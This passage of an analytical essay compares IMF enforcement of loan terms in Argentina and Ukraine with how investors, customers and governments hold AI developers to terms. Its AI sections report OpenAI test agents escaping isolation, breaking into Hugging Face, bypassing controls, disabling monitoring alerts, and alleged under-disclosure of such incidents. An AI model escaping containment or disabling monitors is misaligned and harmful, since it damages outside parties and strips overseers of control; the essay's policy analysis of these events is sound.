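The IMF's exposure cannot explain the 2018 loan, since Argentina owed the IMF nothing at the time. Exposure did not prevent the refusal in 2001 either, although the $14 billion Argentina then owed was a large sum for the IMF. American attitudes fit both decisions better. They explain 2023 less well, when the IMF disbursed money to a left-leaning government that had spent years attacking the 2018 loan, and exposure is the more natural explanation. Both explanations and the program's partial success predict leniency in 2025 and 2026, so these years cannot show which of the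 three mattered most.

Four decisions about one country cannot show whether Washington's wishes influence the IMF's decisions. The economic case for refusing a payment was also much stronger in 2001 than in 2025, because Argentina was trying to defend an exchange rate it could no longer sustain. The IMF might have refused even if Washington had wanted another payment.

The two explanations are also connected. The United States supported the 2018 loan, which created most of the debt that later made Argentina hard to cut off. Argentina can therefore keep receiving favorable treatment after US interest fades, because the debt remains when governments change in Washington and Buenos Aires.

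The payments Argentina owes show how far the IMF's leverage has shrunk. In May 2026, IMF staff expected the fund to pay Argentina about $1.9 billion that year and to receive about $4.5 billion in interest and repayments. The amount due to the IMF rises to $7.8 billion in 2027, when Argentina holds a presidential election, and to $11.9 billion in 2030. Staff described Argentina's ability to pay as "subject to exceptional risks". If Argentina cannot borrow enough from private investors by the time these payments are due, the IMF will have to choose between lending it the money to make them and letting its largest debtor fall behind.

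## Ukraine, a wartime borrower that lenders both indulged and disciplined

Western governments have paid for much of Ukraine's budget since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Cutting Ukraine off could help Russia win the war, so few IMF borrowers have been harder to punish. The IMF has changed its lending rules twice to Ukraine's benefit and has tolerated many unfinished reforms. But Ukraine's importance has not let it break its promises freely. Lenders have held back money, and in July 2025 Ukraine's parliament reversed a law nine days after passing it, while European aid was at stake.

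### Stalled programs before 2022

Ukraine already mattered to the West in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and backed an armed uprising in the east. The IMF has approved six programs for Ukraine since then, not counting emergency loans, and none of the first five paid out in full.

| Approved | Size | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | $17.0 billion | About $4.6 billion |
| March 2015 | $17.5 billion | About $8.5 billion |
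| December 2018 | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| June 2020 | $5.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| March 2023 | $15.6 billion | $10.6 billion |
| February 2026 | $8.1 billion | $2.2 billion by early December 2026 |

A lender may leave part of a loan undisbursed for reasons other than punishing the borrower. The IMF replaced Ukraine's 2014 loan with a larger one because the fighting had invalidated its forecasts. VOVWORLD reported that the 2023 program assumed the war would end by late 2025.

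The 2015 program is a better example of enforcement. After making a payment in August 2015, the IMF paid nothing for 13 months. During that time, the economy minister resigned, complaining of corruption, and the IMF's managing director, Christine Lagarde, warned that the program could hardly continue without a new effort against corruption. The program's last payment came in April 2017. By the time the IMF approved a new loan in December 2018, parliament had created a special anti-corruption court and the government had raised household gas prices by nearly a quarter, both of which the IMF had demanded.

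The 2020 program stalled too. The central bank governor resigned within weeks of its approval, citing political pressure, and the constitutional court later struck down rules that made officials declare their assets. The IMF did not complete the first review until November 2021, 17 months after approving the loan. The EU was also strict at times. It refused to pay the last €600 million of a €1.8 billion loan at the end of 2017 because Ukraine had missed four conditions, but it approved another €1 billion the next year.

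These delays were much longer than any Russia faced before its 1998 default. But lenders could be strict with Ukraine at fairly low risk in those years, because the war in the east had settled into a limited conflict and Ukraine could borrow elsewhere, as it did in September 2017 by selling $3 billion of bonds. The delays therefore show that lenders would discipline a friendly government, but not that they would do so when its survival was in doubt.

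### The unpaid debt to Russia

While the IMF was holding back money over corruption, it also changed a rule that would have let Russia block the program. The IMF had long refused to lend to countries in arrears to other governments. Russia had lent Ukraine $3 billion in December 2013, shortly before protesters drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, and the debt fell due on December 20, 2015. A default threatened the whole $17.5 billion program, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF rule-change sustains lending to Ukraine* (2016).

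The IMF's board discussed the rule on December 8, twelve days before the deadline. Under the old policy, the IMF relied on the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments that reschedules debts by consensus. If the club reached a deal, the IMF treated arrears to governments outside it as settled. Without a deal, a single government could stop the IMF from lending by refusing to restructure its claim. Under the new policy, which the IMF (2015) set out in a press release, it can lend despite such arrears if three conditions hold:

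- The country needs the money promptly and is following appropriate policies.
- It is negotiating in good faith, and the creditor is unwilling to contribute what the program requires.
- Lending would not unduly damage the IMF's ability to raise money from governments in future cases.

The third condition normally fails if the holdouts account for most of the contribution needed from governments. This rule protects large groups of creditors but not a lone one. The change took effect immediately and covered existing loans and arrears, so it could apply to Ukraine.

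Russia's finance minister immediately criticized the decision, according to Reuters' *IMF rule change keeps Ukraine support; Russia complains* (2015). In the IMF's transcript of a press call (2015), a questioner asked the Fund's general counsel, Sean Hagan, about Russia's charge that the motives were political. He replied that the reform fixed a general weakness and was no less legitimate for having a case that illustrated it.

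Good evidence supports his view. IMF staff had advocated a change since 1989, and a staff paper raised the problem again in May 2013, before Russia made the loan. *The IMF Outfoxes Putin*, by the economist Anders Åslund (2015), presents the decision as a defeat for Russia's president but also traces it to the growth of lending by newer creditors such as China. Still, the IMF had kept the old rule for decades and changed it less than two weeks before the rule would have hurt Ukraine. The reform was probably sound and overdue, but Ukraine's situation probably determined its timing.

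In 2010 the board had also changed a rule that stood in the way of a loan, but this time it debated the change openly, on the basis of a separate paper. The new policy also left room for judgment, and Hagan said that no IMF policy was "self-executing". Ukraine's good faith was debatable because it denied that its debt to Russia was a debt between governments. In September 2016 the board resumed lending with the Russian debt still unpaid.

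### Lending during a war

In 2022 the IMF gave Ukraine small emergency loans with few conditions. A full program requires the IMF to show that the country will recover financially and repay, which is hardly possible when nobody knows how long a war will last or how much it will destroy. In March 2023 Ukraine was seeking about $15 billion, and *IMF approves rule change that would allow new Ukraine loan program* (Lawder, 2023) reported that the existing rules did not allow a non-emergency loan of this kind.

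On March 15, the IMF's board considered a policy change for countries facing "exceptionally high uncertainty" from a shock outside their control, according to *Changes to the Fund's Financing Assurances Policy* (2023). Under the new policy, staff must work out full baseline and downside scenarios and show that the program could succeed in both. Creditor governments may promise debt relief immediately and settle the details once the uncertainty has passed. They can also give assurances that the borrower will be able to repay the IMF. Directors saw considerable risks in this, including to the IMF's reputation, but thought the option of helping such countries was worth having (IMF 2023).

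The $15.6 billion program followed two weeks later. In February 2026 the IMF replaced it with a four-year program of $8.1 billion, or 295 percent of Ukraine's quota, and paid out about $1.5 billion immediately (IMF 2026).

The IMF's *Ukraine* (2026), the staff report for the first review, projects IMF loans of $8.2 billion between 2026 and 2029, but only $2.2 billion after subtracting Ukraine's payments to the IMF. The EU is expected to supply about $105 billion of the $140 billion that Ukraine needs in the same period, much of it through a €90 billion loan for 2026 and 2027 that Ukraine must repay only if Russia pays reparations. The IMF's approval matters mainly because other lenders rely on it, so the EU now has more direct power over Ukraine's budget.

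### The anti-corruption law of July 2025

Ukraine has two specialized agencies for high-level corruption, an investigative bureau (NABU) and a prosecutor's office (SAPO). Foreign lenders played a large part in creating them. The IMF made the bureau a condition of its lending after 2014, and the EU linked it to visa-free travel for Ukrainians. In June 2025 the bureau named a deputy prime minister as a suspect. The next month, parliament gave the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, power over both agencies' cases.

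| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | The security service and prosecutors search the homes of bureau employees |
| July 22 | Parliament passes the law with 263 votes; President Volodymyr Zelensky signs it; protests begin that evening |
| July 23 | The head of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, asks for an explanation; Zelensky promises a new bill |
| July 24 | Zelensky sends parliament a bill restoring the agencies' independence |
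| July 25 | The Commission says it will pay only about €3 billion of a planned €4.5 billion |
| July 31 | Parliament passes the new bill by 331 votes to none, and Zelensky signs it |

The EU's announcement of the reduced payment cannot have caused Zelensky's retreat, because it came a day after he had sent parliament his new bill. The official reason for the cut was that Ukraine had completed only 13 of the 16 reforms due for that payment. The unfinished ones included appointing judges to the anti-corruption court. Ukraine could still collect the €1.5 billion by finishing them later.

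The withheld €1.5 billion was only about 3 percent of the roughly $52 billion in foreign financing that Ukraine received in 2025, but it may have mattered as a warning. On the day of the vote, a Commission spokesperson had said that European aid depended on progress in judicial reform and democratic governance. The reduced payment made the threat of losing much more aid more believable while parliament was preparing to vote again, and that threat was a stronger reason to back down than the €1.5 billion itself.

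The protests best fit the timing of Zelensky's reversal. They were the largest since the full-scale invasion began, and soldiers and veterans joined them. G7 ambassadors expressed concern on July 21, but Zelensky signed the law anyway. He changed course only after crowds gathered in Kyiv and other cities. However, European criticism also grew sharper during the same two days, so the timing does not show how much of the effect came from the protests.

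The protests and the prospect of EU membership were linked. Many Ukrainians wanted independent anti-corruption agencies partly because they wanted to join the EU, and European officials were warning that the law would set back accession. Most plausibly, the protests forced a quick decision, and Ukraine's leaders had too much to lose, in EU money and the prospect of membership, to wait for the protesters to go home. A similar attempt had failed in December 2017, when parliament dropped a bill that would have made it easier to dismiss the bureau's leadership after the United States, the EU and the IMF objected. There had been no comparable protests then. Foreign pressure could therefore work without protests on that scale, at least before a bill became law.

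The IMF had little immediate leverage in July 2025. It had completed a review on June 30 and paid about $500 million, so it would have no other payment to withhold for months. But the EU happened to be deciding on a payment the week of the dispute.

The reversal had practical effects. In November 2025 the bureau revealed an investigation into alleged kickbacks at Energoatom, the state nuclear power company. Two ministers lost their jobs and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned. The investigation probably would not have gone that far if a prosecutor general close to the president had controlled it.

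### Why the tax reforms slipped

Ukraine's tax promises fared very differently, although the same lenders wanted them during the same war. In July 2026 the IMF's board postponed or weakened several structural benchmarks, which a borrower can miss without needing a waiver.

| Promised reform | Original deadline | What the IMF accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A package of tax measures | End of March 2026 | Taxes on online platforms and small parcels by the end of July; value-added tax (VAT) for small businesses by April 2027, effective in 2028 |
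| A bill against shifting profits abroad | End of June 2026 | A narrower bill by the end of August, which keeps an exemption for certain foreign companies |
| New checks on officials' asset declarations | End of June 2026 | End of September |
| A study of energy subsidies | End of July 2026 | End of October |

Ukraine missed all three benchmarks due in the first quarter, though it completed two of them late. It also missed the June target for foreign currency reserves by a wide margin, but the board granted a waiver and paid about $690 million. The press release called performance "broadly satisfactory", while the staff report called it "mixed, with notable slippages".

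Reversing the anti-corruption law was much easier than passing these taxes. Parliament had broken the earlier commitment with a single law on a known date, and it could repair the damage by passing another in one sitting, at no cost to the budget or voters. Failing to pass a tax is a less visible breach because the government can always say it is still trying. Making small businesses charge VAT also costs many people money. Ukrainians protested to defend the anti-corruption bureau, but a VAT registration rule would be unlikely to draw similar public support.

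European governments had good reason to want the taxes, because they may have to cover whatever Ukraine does not collect. Ukraine's parliament still did not act in time. A lender that wants a condition kept seems to need allies inside the country, or at least a remedy that does not make new enemies there.

In June, however, Hrazhdan (2026), in *IMF Approves Ukraine Tranche Despite Stalled Tax Reforms*, reported being told that the IMF's patience would not last much longer. The IMF's next mission left Kyiv in September without an agreement, according to Мінфін's *МВФ поїхав із Києва без угоди* (2026), and the IMF combined the second review with the third. The prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, warned that stalled reforms could cost the country billions. Parliament then passed the parcel tax and a law on cryptocurrency. Culverwell (2026) reported in *Ukraine reaches deal on $1.6 billion IMF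 tranche as negotiations conclude* that IMF staff and the government reached agreement on December 6.

Ukraine had met its numerical targets for September but only four of six benchmarks, and the IMF postponed the deadline for one, on the state audit office, to August 2027, according to the news aggregator h.ua's *Україна та МВФ завершили переговори щодо другого та третього переглядів програми EFF* (2026). The IMF's board had yet to approve the $1.6 billion. By then Ukraine had gone more than four months without an IMF payment, which resembles the short punishments that Stone's model predicts for important borrowers. The government had persuaded parliament to pass part of what it had promised the IMF.

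### Favoritism or sound judgment

Many of these concessions may be good judgment. Strict lending is mainly a defense against moral hazard, but the prospect of an IMF loan does not make a government more likely to be invaded. Conditions written in peacetime can also become harmful in a war. Few people would call it favoritism, for example, to delay increases in heating bills while Russia is bombing power stations. Ukrainian households pay only about 55 percent of what comparable energy contracts cost, and IMF staff put the cost of the energy subsidies at 2.2 percent of GDP a year or more. The staff nevertheless want the government to protect poor households before it starts to raise prices, possibly in 2027.

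Ukraine has also kept many of its promises. It met every numerical target for March 2026, and its tax revenue was 22 percent above the minimum. The lender set and checked these targets, so it did not treat the war as an excuse for everything.

Asking whether the war caused each failure is a fair way to tell judgment from favoritism. The war plausibly caused the shortfall in reserves, since staff cite import prices raised by the fighting in the Middle East and greater demand for foreign cash amid the uncertainty. The war is a weaker explanation for the failure on asset declaration checks, which an agency could introduce by regulation, without a vote in parliament. Staff blame most of the other delays on deadlock in parliament and resistance from vested interests. The war partly caused that deadlock too, because martial law prevents elections and Ukraine still has the parliament it elected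 in 2019.

The forecasts are harder to defend. In July 2026 the board agreed that the program was "fully financed" even in the worse of its two scenarios, and staff expected the economy to grow by 3.5 percent in 2027. By late September preliminary IMF estimates put the funding gap through 2029 at up to $54 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Culverwell cites. By November the IMF expected the economy to shrink by 1 percent in 2027, according to h.ua's *МВФ наблизився до угоди про $1,6 млрд для України* (2026). The IMF was by then assuming that the war would continue throughout 2027, and Russian attacks had intensified, so the July forecast was not necessarily dishonest. But the IMF can approve a wartime program only if the worse scenario is severe enough to test it, and the July scenario was out of date within months.

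The 2023 policy also treats countries less equally than its wording suggests. Any member can apply, but a program requires other governments to promise debt relief, financing and support for repayment. A country at war without rich allies, such as Sudan, could hardly get those promises, however good its policies.

A large group of IMF shareholders has pledged enough support for Ukraine to meet all its obligations to the IMF. This is an improvement on Greece in 2010, because the governments that want the lending carry more of the risk. But it gives the IMF less reason to insist on reforms, since it can expect to be repaid even if the program fails.

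## Whether funders, customers and governments would enforce terms against AI developers

A frontier AI developer resembles a large borrower in that it needs enormous amounts of money, gets much of it in installments, and could be held to its promises by parties that often want it to succeed. But the research on the IMF and the World Bank is about governments, so applying it to AI companies is an inference. The direct evidence is mainly some investment contracts, a dispute between one developer and the US military, and two states' dealings with OpenAI.

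### Who would play which part

No single institution sets and enforces terms for AI developers as the IMF does for governments that borrow from it. Investors, customers and governments could each have to enforce terms, and each has something different to withhold.

| | Investor | Customer | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can withhold | The next installment, or tranche | Orders, or the renewal of a contract | An approval the developer still needs; it can also sue |
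| What a waiver would look like | Paying although the developer missed a condition | Renewing after a breach | Not investigating, or settling for a promise to improve |
| What punishment could cost it | Part of the value of the shares it already owns | A tool its staff rely on | Jobs, tax revenue, or a lead over a rival country |

A developer's patron would be a powerful party that presses the enforcer to be lenient. The most likely patron is a national government that considers the developer vital to its economy or armed forces. That government might also be the enforcer, and its attitude could change quickly, as the US government's did toward Pakistan in 2001.

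Time inconsistency would arise in much the same way as in lending. An investor may sincerely intend, when it signs, to stop paying a developer that turns out to be reckless. By the time the developer breaks its promise, the investor owns a large part of the company, and cutting off funding would reduce the value of its own stake. If Stone's model applies to AI developers, valued developers will break their terms more often than minor ones, and enforcers will punish them briefly and accept some improvement in place of full compliance. Stone tested the model statistically on governments, but enforcers have punished AI developers too rarely for anyone to do the same with them.

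### Investments paid in installments

SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed on March 31, 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, with up to $10 billion of that to come from other investors. Under SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would get $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall from up to $30 billion to $10 billion if OpenAI had not reorganized how its for-profit arm shared out returns by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026.

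OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. On December 26, SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share of the investment in OpenAI, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

The condition worked much like an IMF prior action, and it protected SoftBank. After the reorganization, SoftBank could convert its holding into preferred shares, which would be repaid before ordinary shares. SoftBank also had an easier choice than the IMF usually does about whether to carry out its threat. The investment was worth less to SoftBank without the reorganization, and carrying out the threat would have let it keep $12.5 billion of its own money, so the threat was fairly credible.

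In February 2026 SoftBank promised OpenAI another $30 billion in three equal payments. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions no conditions beyond "customary closing conditions". SoftBank made all three payments on schedule, as the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 confirms in its report on SoftBank's results, *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Between the second and third payments, OpenAI had the most serious safety failure it has made public. AI agents it was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

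| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1 | SoftBank pays its second $10 billion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the break-in |
| July 31 | Amazon discloses that it has finished investing $50 billion in OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI acknowledges that its models bypassed controls and compromised some of its own research systems |
| September | California's attorney general announces an investigation |
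| September 30 | The attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| October 1 | SoftBank pays its third $10 billion |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

SoftBank made its last payment within about a day of the subpoena. This is weak evidence of leniency because SoftBank may have had no right to withhold the money. Its announcements mention no safety condition, and the full contract is not public.

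SoftBank would also have had a strong reason to pay if the payment had carried a safety condition. Its stake had reached about 13 percent, and the latest funding round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026), a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). The stake was therefore worth about $110 billion. If withholding the payment had reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, SoftBank would have lost about $11 billion on paper, more than the payment itself. It had also sold bonds in September to fund the payment.

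Amazon's contract is more informative because Amazon had to publish a version of it. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the $35 billion would be due when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or sold its shares to the public, though Amazon could pay earlier. The published version omits the milestones, the definition of a serious breach and several payment conditions. One of the omitted terms could concern safety, though GeekWire reports that most outside speculation was about how capable OpenAI's models would become.

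The terms that are visible in Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) suggest how a safety condition would fare:

- Amazon can waive the conditions for payment by itself. At the IMF, the whole board decides.
- OpenAI's own chief executive or finance chief certifies that the company has kept its promises. IMF staff review a borrower's figures themselves.
- Nobody outside the agreement can enforce any part of it, so members of the public could not rely on a safety condition even if they knew of one.
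- Either company can ask a court to order the other to perform. OpenAI could therefore sue for the money if Amazon withheld it without a contractual reason, whereas an IMF arrangement is not a contract.

Amazon also sells to OpenAI. GeekWire reports that OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over eight years, twice Amazon's whole investment. The $35 billion commitment would end if a related agreement between the two companies ended. If they quarreled over safety, Amazon could therefore lose a very large customer as well as some of the value of its shares.

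Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It gave no reason, and OpenAI had not gone public. OpenAI may have reached a milestone, or Amazon may have used its right to pay early. It is also unclear whether the last payment came before or after the break-in became known.

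Amazon's investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, follows the same pattern. In April 2026 Amazon said it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more "tied to certain commercial milestones". The Miami Herald (2026) reports that Amazon has no representative on Anthropic's board or on the trust that helps govern the company. Amazon could still press for safety informally, but its publicly stated terms give it a financial reason to want Anthropic to grow.

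Commercial partners sometimes enforce restrictions on a developer, or at least charge for lifting them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, had the first right to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with other companies. Microsoft relaxed both restrictions in October 2025, and in exchange OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to GeekWire. The IMF receives no comparable payment for granting a waiver. Microsoft was entitled to charge because it was giving up its own advantage, but an investor that sold a waiver of a safety condition would keep the payment while other people bore the added risk.

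The conditions that SoftBank, Amazon and Microsoft have made public all protect their own commercial interests. Investors can evidently set demanding terms and make tens of billions of dollars depend on them. It is untested whether they would do the same to protect the public, because no published contract includes such terms.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A customer has already punished an important AI developer severely, but for insisting on restrictions on how its model could be used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, and the two later negotiated over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, and the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

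When the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The designation went well beyond canceling a contract because it restricts defense contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon as well as the military's own use.

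The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering a further challenge.

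Stone's model can explain why the department was harsher than the lending studies might lead one to expect toward a supplier whose product it had built into its systems. Withdrawing from Claude had drawbacks, but the department could turn to other models because it had signed contracts of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. It also buys from thousands of companies over decades, so it has a good deal to gain from a reputation for not letting suppliers dictate how it fights. An enforcer in the same position could be equally firm about a safety term, if it cared about one.

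Both sides could say they were defending the public. The department was protecting its freedom of action, which it considered necessary for national security, and the court accepted that it had a legal basis for doing so. Anthropic's restrictions would protect people outside the contract, such as Americans under surveillance, and may also have helped its reputation with customers and staff. The dispute shows that a customer will give something up to defend terms it wants, but not that customers will do the same for terms that mainly protect others.

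Anthropic was also an enforcer in this dispute. It held to its restrictions against a customer that could do it great harm, whereas the IMF has often failed to hold important borrowers to its terms. The contract was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but the wider penalty was not trivial. By April 2026 Anthropic had said that its fight with the government threatened its business, and its October filing for a public share sale lists the Pentagon among the risks to the company, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

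The administration did not act as a single body toward Anthropic. In early September Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, publicly reaffirmed the designation a day after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made remarks about the company. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. An IMF borrower can usually look to the US Treasury for the American position, whereas an AI developer may have support in one department and opposition in another. That support helps little if the opposing department controls the contract.

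### The attorneys general and OpenAI

Governments can also hold a developer to terms without funding it or buying from it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it reorganized its business arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee the charitable assets of nonprofits and could have gone to court to stop the change.

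On October 28, 2025 both attorneys general, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, announced that they would not oppose it, after OpenAI had accepted a series of conditions. Several of these concerned safety:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
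- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, up to halting the release of a model.

The published investment contracts lack conditions like these. SoftBank's deadline probably helped the attorneys general get them. OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it did not reorganize in time, so it had a strong reason to settle with two officials who could delay it. Stone wants lenders to use this kind of leverage before they sign a loan. Once the attorneys general had let the reorganization go ahead, they could no longer threaten to refuse it. The World Bank has the same problem after it pays out a policy loan.

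The conditions also leave much of their enforcement to OpenAI, the organization they are meant to restrain. The OpenAI Foundation can overrule the company on safety, but it also owns a large stake in the company. The power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing models internally.

California went beyond the conditions on November 16, 2026, when Bonta sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also states that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control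 of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point resembles the IMF's principle of uniform treatment. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and Pusateri's objection would be stronger if other developers' agents had done comparable damage to an outside company and California had ignored it.

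As Xinhua describes them, the legal claims rest on general state law, not on the 2025 conditions. Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the whole community shares. He did not need to show that OpenAI had broken its agreement with him, so the suit is poor evidence that the agreement is enforceable. It is still good evidence that a state will act against a developer that matters to its economy.

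It is uncertain how much the suit could hurt OpenAI. The law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two defendants would owe about $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers as separate violations, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants the court to order changes in how the company works. Those orders may matter most, because a company as rich as OpenAI can pay a fine without changing its practices.

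Bonta was defending the public's interest more directly than the investors or the Pentagon were. California owns no stake in OpenAI that would gain from stricter safety, and Hugging Face could have sued on its own behalf. Elected officials also benefit from being seen to take on powerful companies, but here Bonta's political interest seems to have matched the public's. That could change if voters come to care more about the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings.

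The suit's deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised, so developers can reduce their exposure to such claims by promising less. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but it will probably be harder to prove, because the state must show that testing dangerous models in private interferes with the public's rights.

### Where the comparison with lending breaks down

An IMF borrower that follows its program is more likely to repay, so the conditions partly protect the lender, whereas safety terms mostly protect people who are not party to the agreement. SoftBank takes about 13 percent of any gain or loss in OpenAI's value, but it bears none of the harm to outsiders unless a court makes OpenAI pay for it. In its filing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a loss that would fall almost entirely on people who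 own none of its shares. This makes investors less likely than lenders to insist on the terms. Lawsuits can turn harm to others into a loss for shareholders, so California's suit might do more to make investors careful than their own contracts do. However, a lender's exposure can also discourage it from enforcing its terms. The IMF kept paying Argentina partly because its own money was at stake.

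The IMF also deals with nearly every country in the world and expects to do so for decades, so it benefits from a reputation for firmness. An investor with shares in two or three developers has little such reputation to protect and may never write another contract like the one in dispute, so it has less reason to enforce its terms. This problem is much smaller for governments and very large customers, which also deal with many companies over a long time. The small number of frontier developers may even help enforcement, because all of them will be watching what happens to OpenAI in California.

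A funder's threat to withhold money is weaker when the borrower can get it elsewhere, as the World Bank found when Angola turned to China. Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in its latest round, led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, so a single SoftBank payment of $10 billion was about 8 percent of the total. Anthropic depends even less on any one investor. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion, still has $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. But it also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The suppliers of that computing power might have more leverage than Anthropic's shareholders, if they were willing to lose the sales.

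Competition among developers helps whoever is enforcing terms, just as competition among funders helps the developer. The Defense Department could punish Anthropic because it could buy from other developers. A customer with only one suitable supplier, or a government that believes its security depends on one company, would be in the same position as the G7 with Russia in 1998. Enforcement should therefore be easiest while several developers have models of similar quality, and would get harder if one developer's models became much better than the rest.

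Safety breaches are usually harder to see than missed loan targets. IMF staff can check a country's reserves and budget deficit, and even then Russia misreported its reserves and Pakistan its deficit. AI developers do most of their testing on their own computers. Boone reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its internal AI agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, so the company itself may not always know what its systems have done. Safety terms also tend to use words such as "adequate" or "reasonable", which leave an enforcer plenty of room to decide that no term was broken. These conditions favor leniency that outsiders would struggle to detect.

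There are exceptions. The break-in had an outside victim, Hugging Face, which carried out its own investigation. A state can also demand documents, which investors cannot do unless their contract allows it. If the complaint is right, OpenAI reported roughly three times as many incidents to California's investigators as it had to the public.

Enforcers of safety terms could also withhold only part of a payment, as the European Union did when Ukraine left reforms unfinished. A small penalty harms the enforcer less, so the threat to impose it is more credible. SoftBank's 2025 contract included a partial cut, from $30 billion to $10 billion, but it was tied to a commercial condition that was easy to verify. Agreeing in advance on how much a developer should lose for each monitoring failure would be much harder, and the developer could more easily dispute the penalty afterward.

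The most important difference is probably that courts and regulators can act against a developer when its funders will not. No court could have made the IMF stop paying Russia, but California did not need SoftBank's consent to sue OpenAI, which it did within seven weeks of SoftBank's last payment. An attorney general who has no money in the company faces less of the conflict that made the IMF's shareholders lenient. This strengthens enforcement, although litigation can take years and developers release new models every few months.

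However, patrons can also put pressure on governments. A national government that wanted to protect a developer could pressure its own agencies, and it might persuade its legislature to override state laws. Courts also enforce the parties' legal rights, which do not always favor safety. OpenAI could have asked a Delaware court to make Amazon pay the $35 billion. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court decided whether the department had the power to exclude Anthropic, and the department used that power against a company trying to keep its restrictions.
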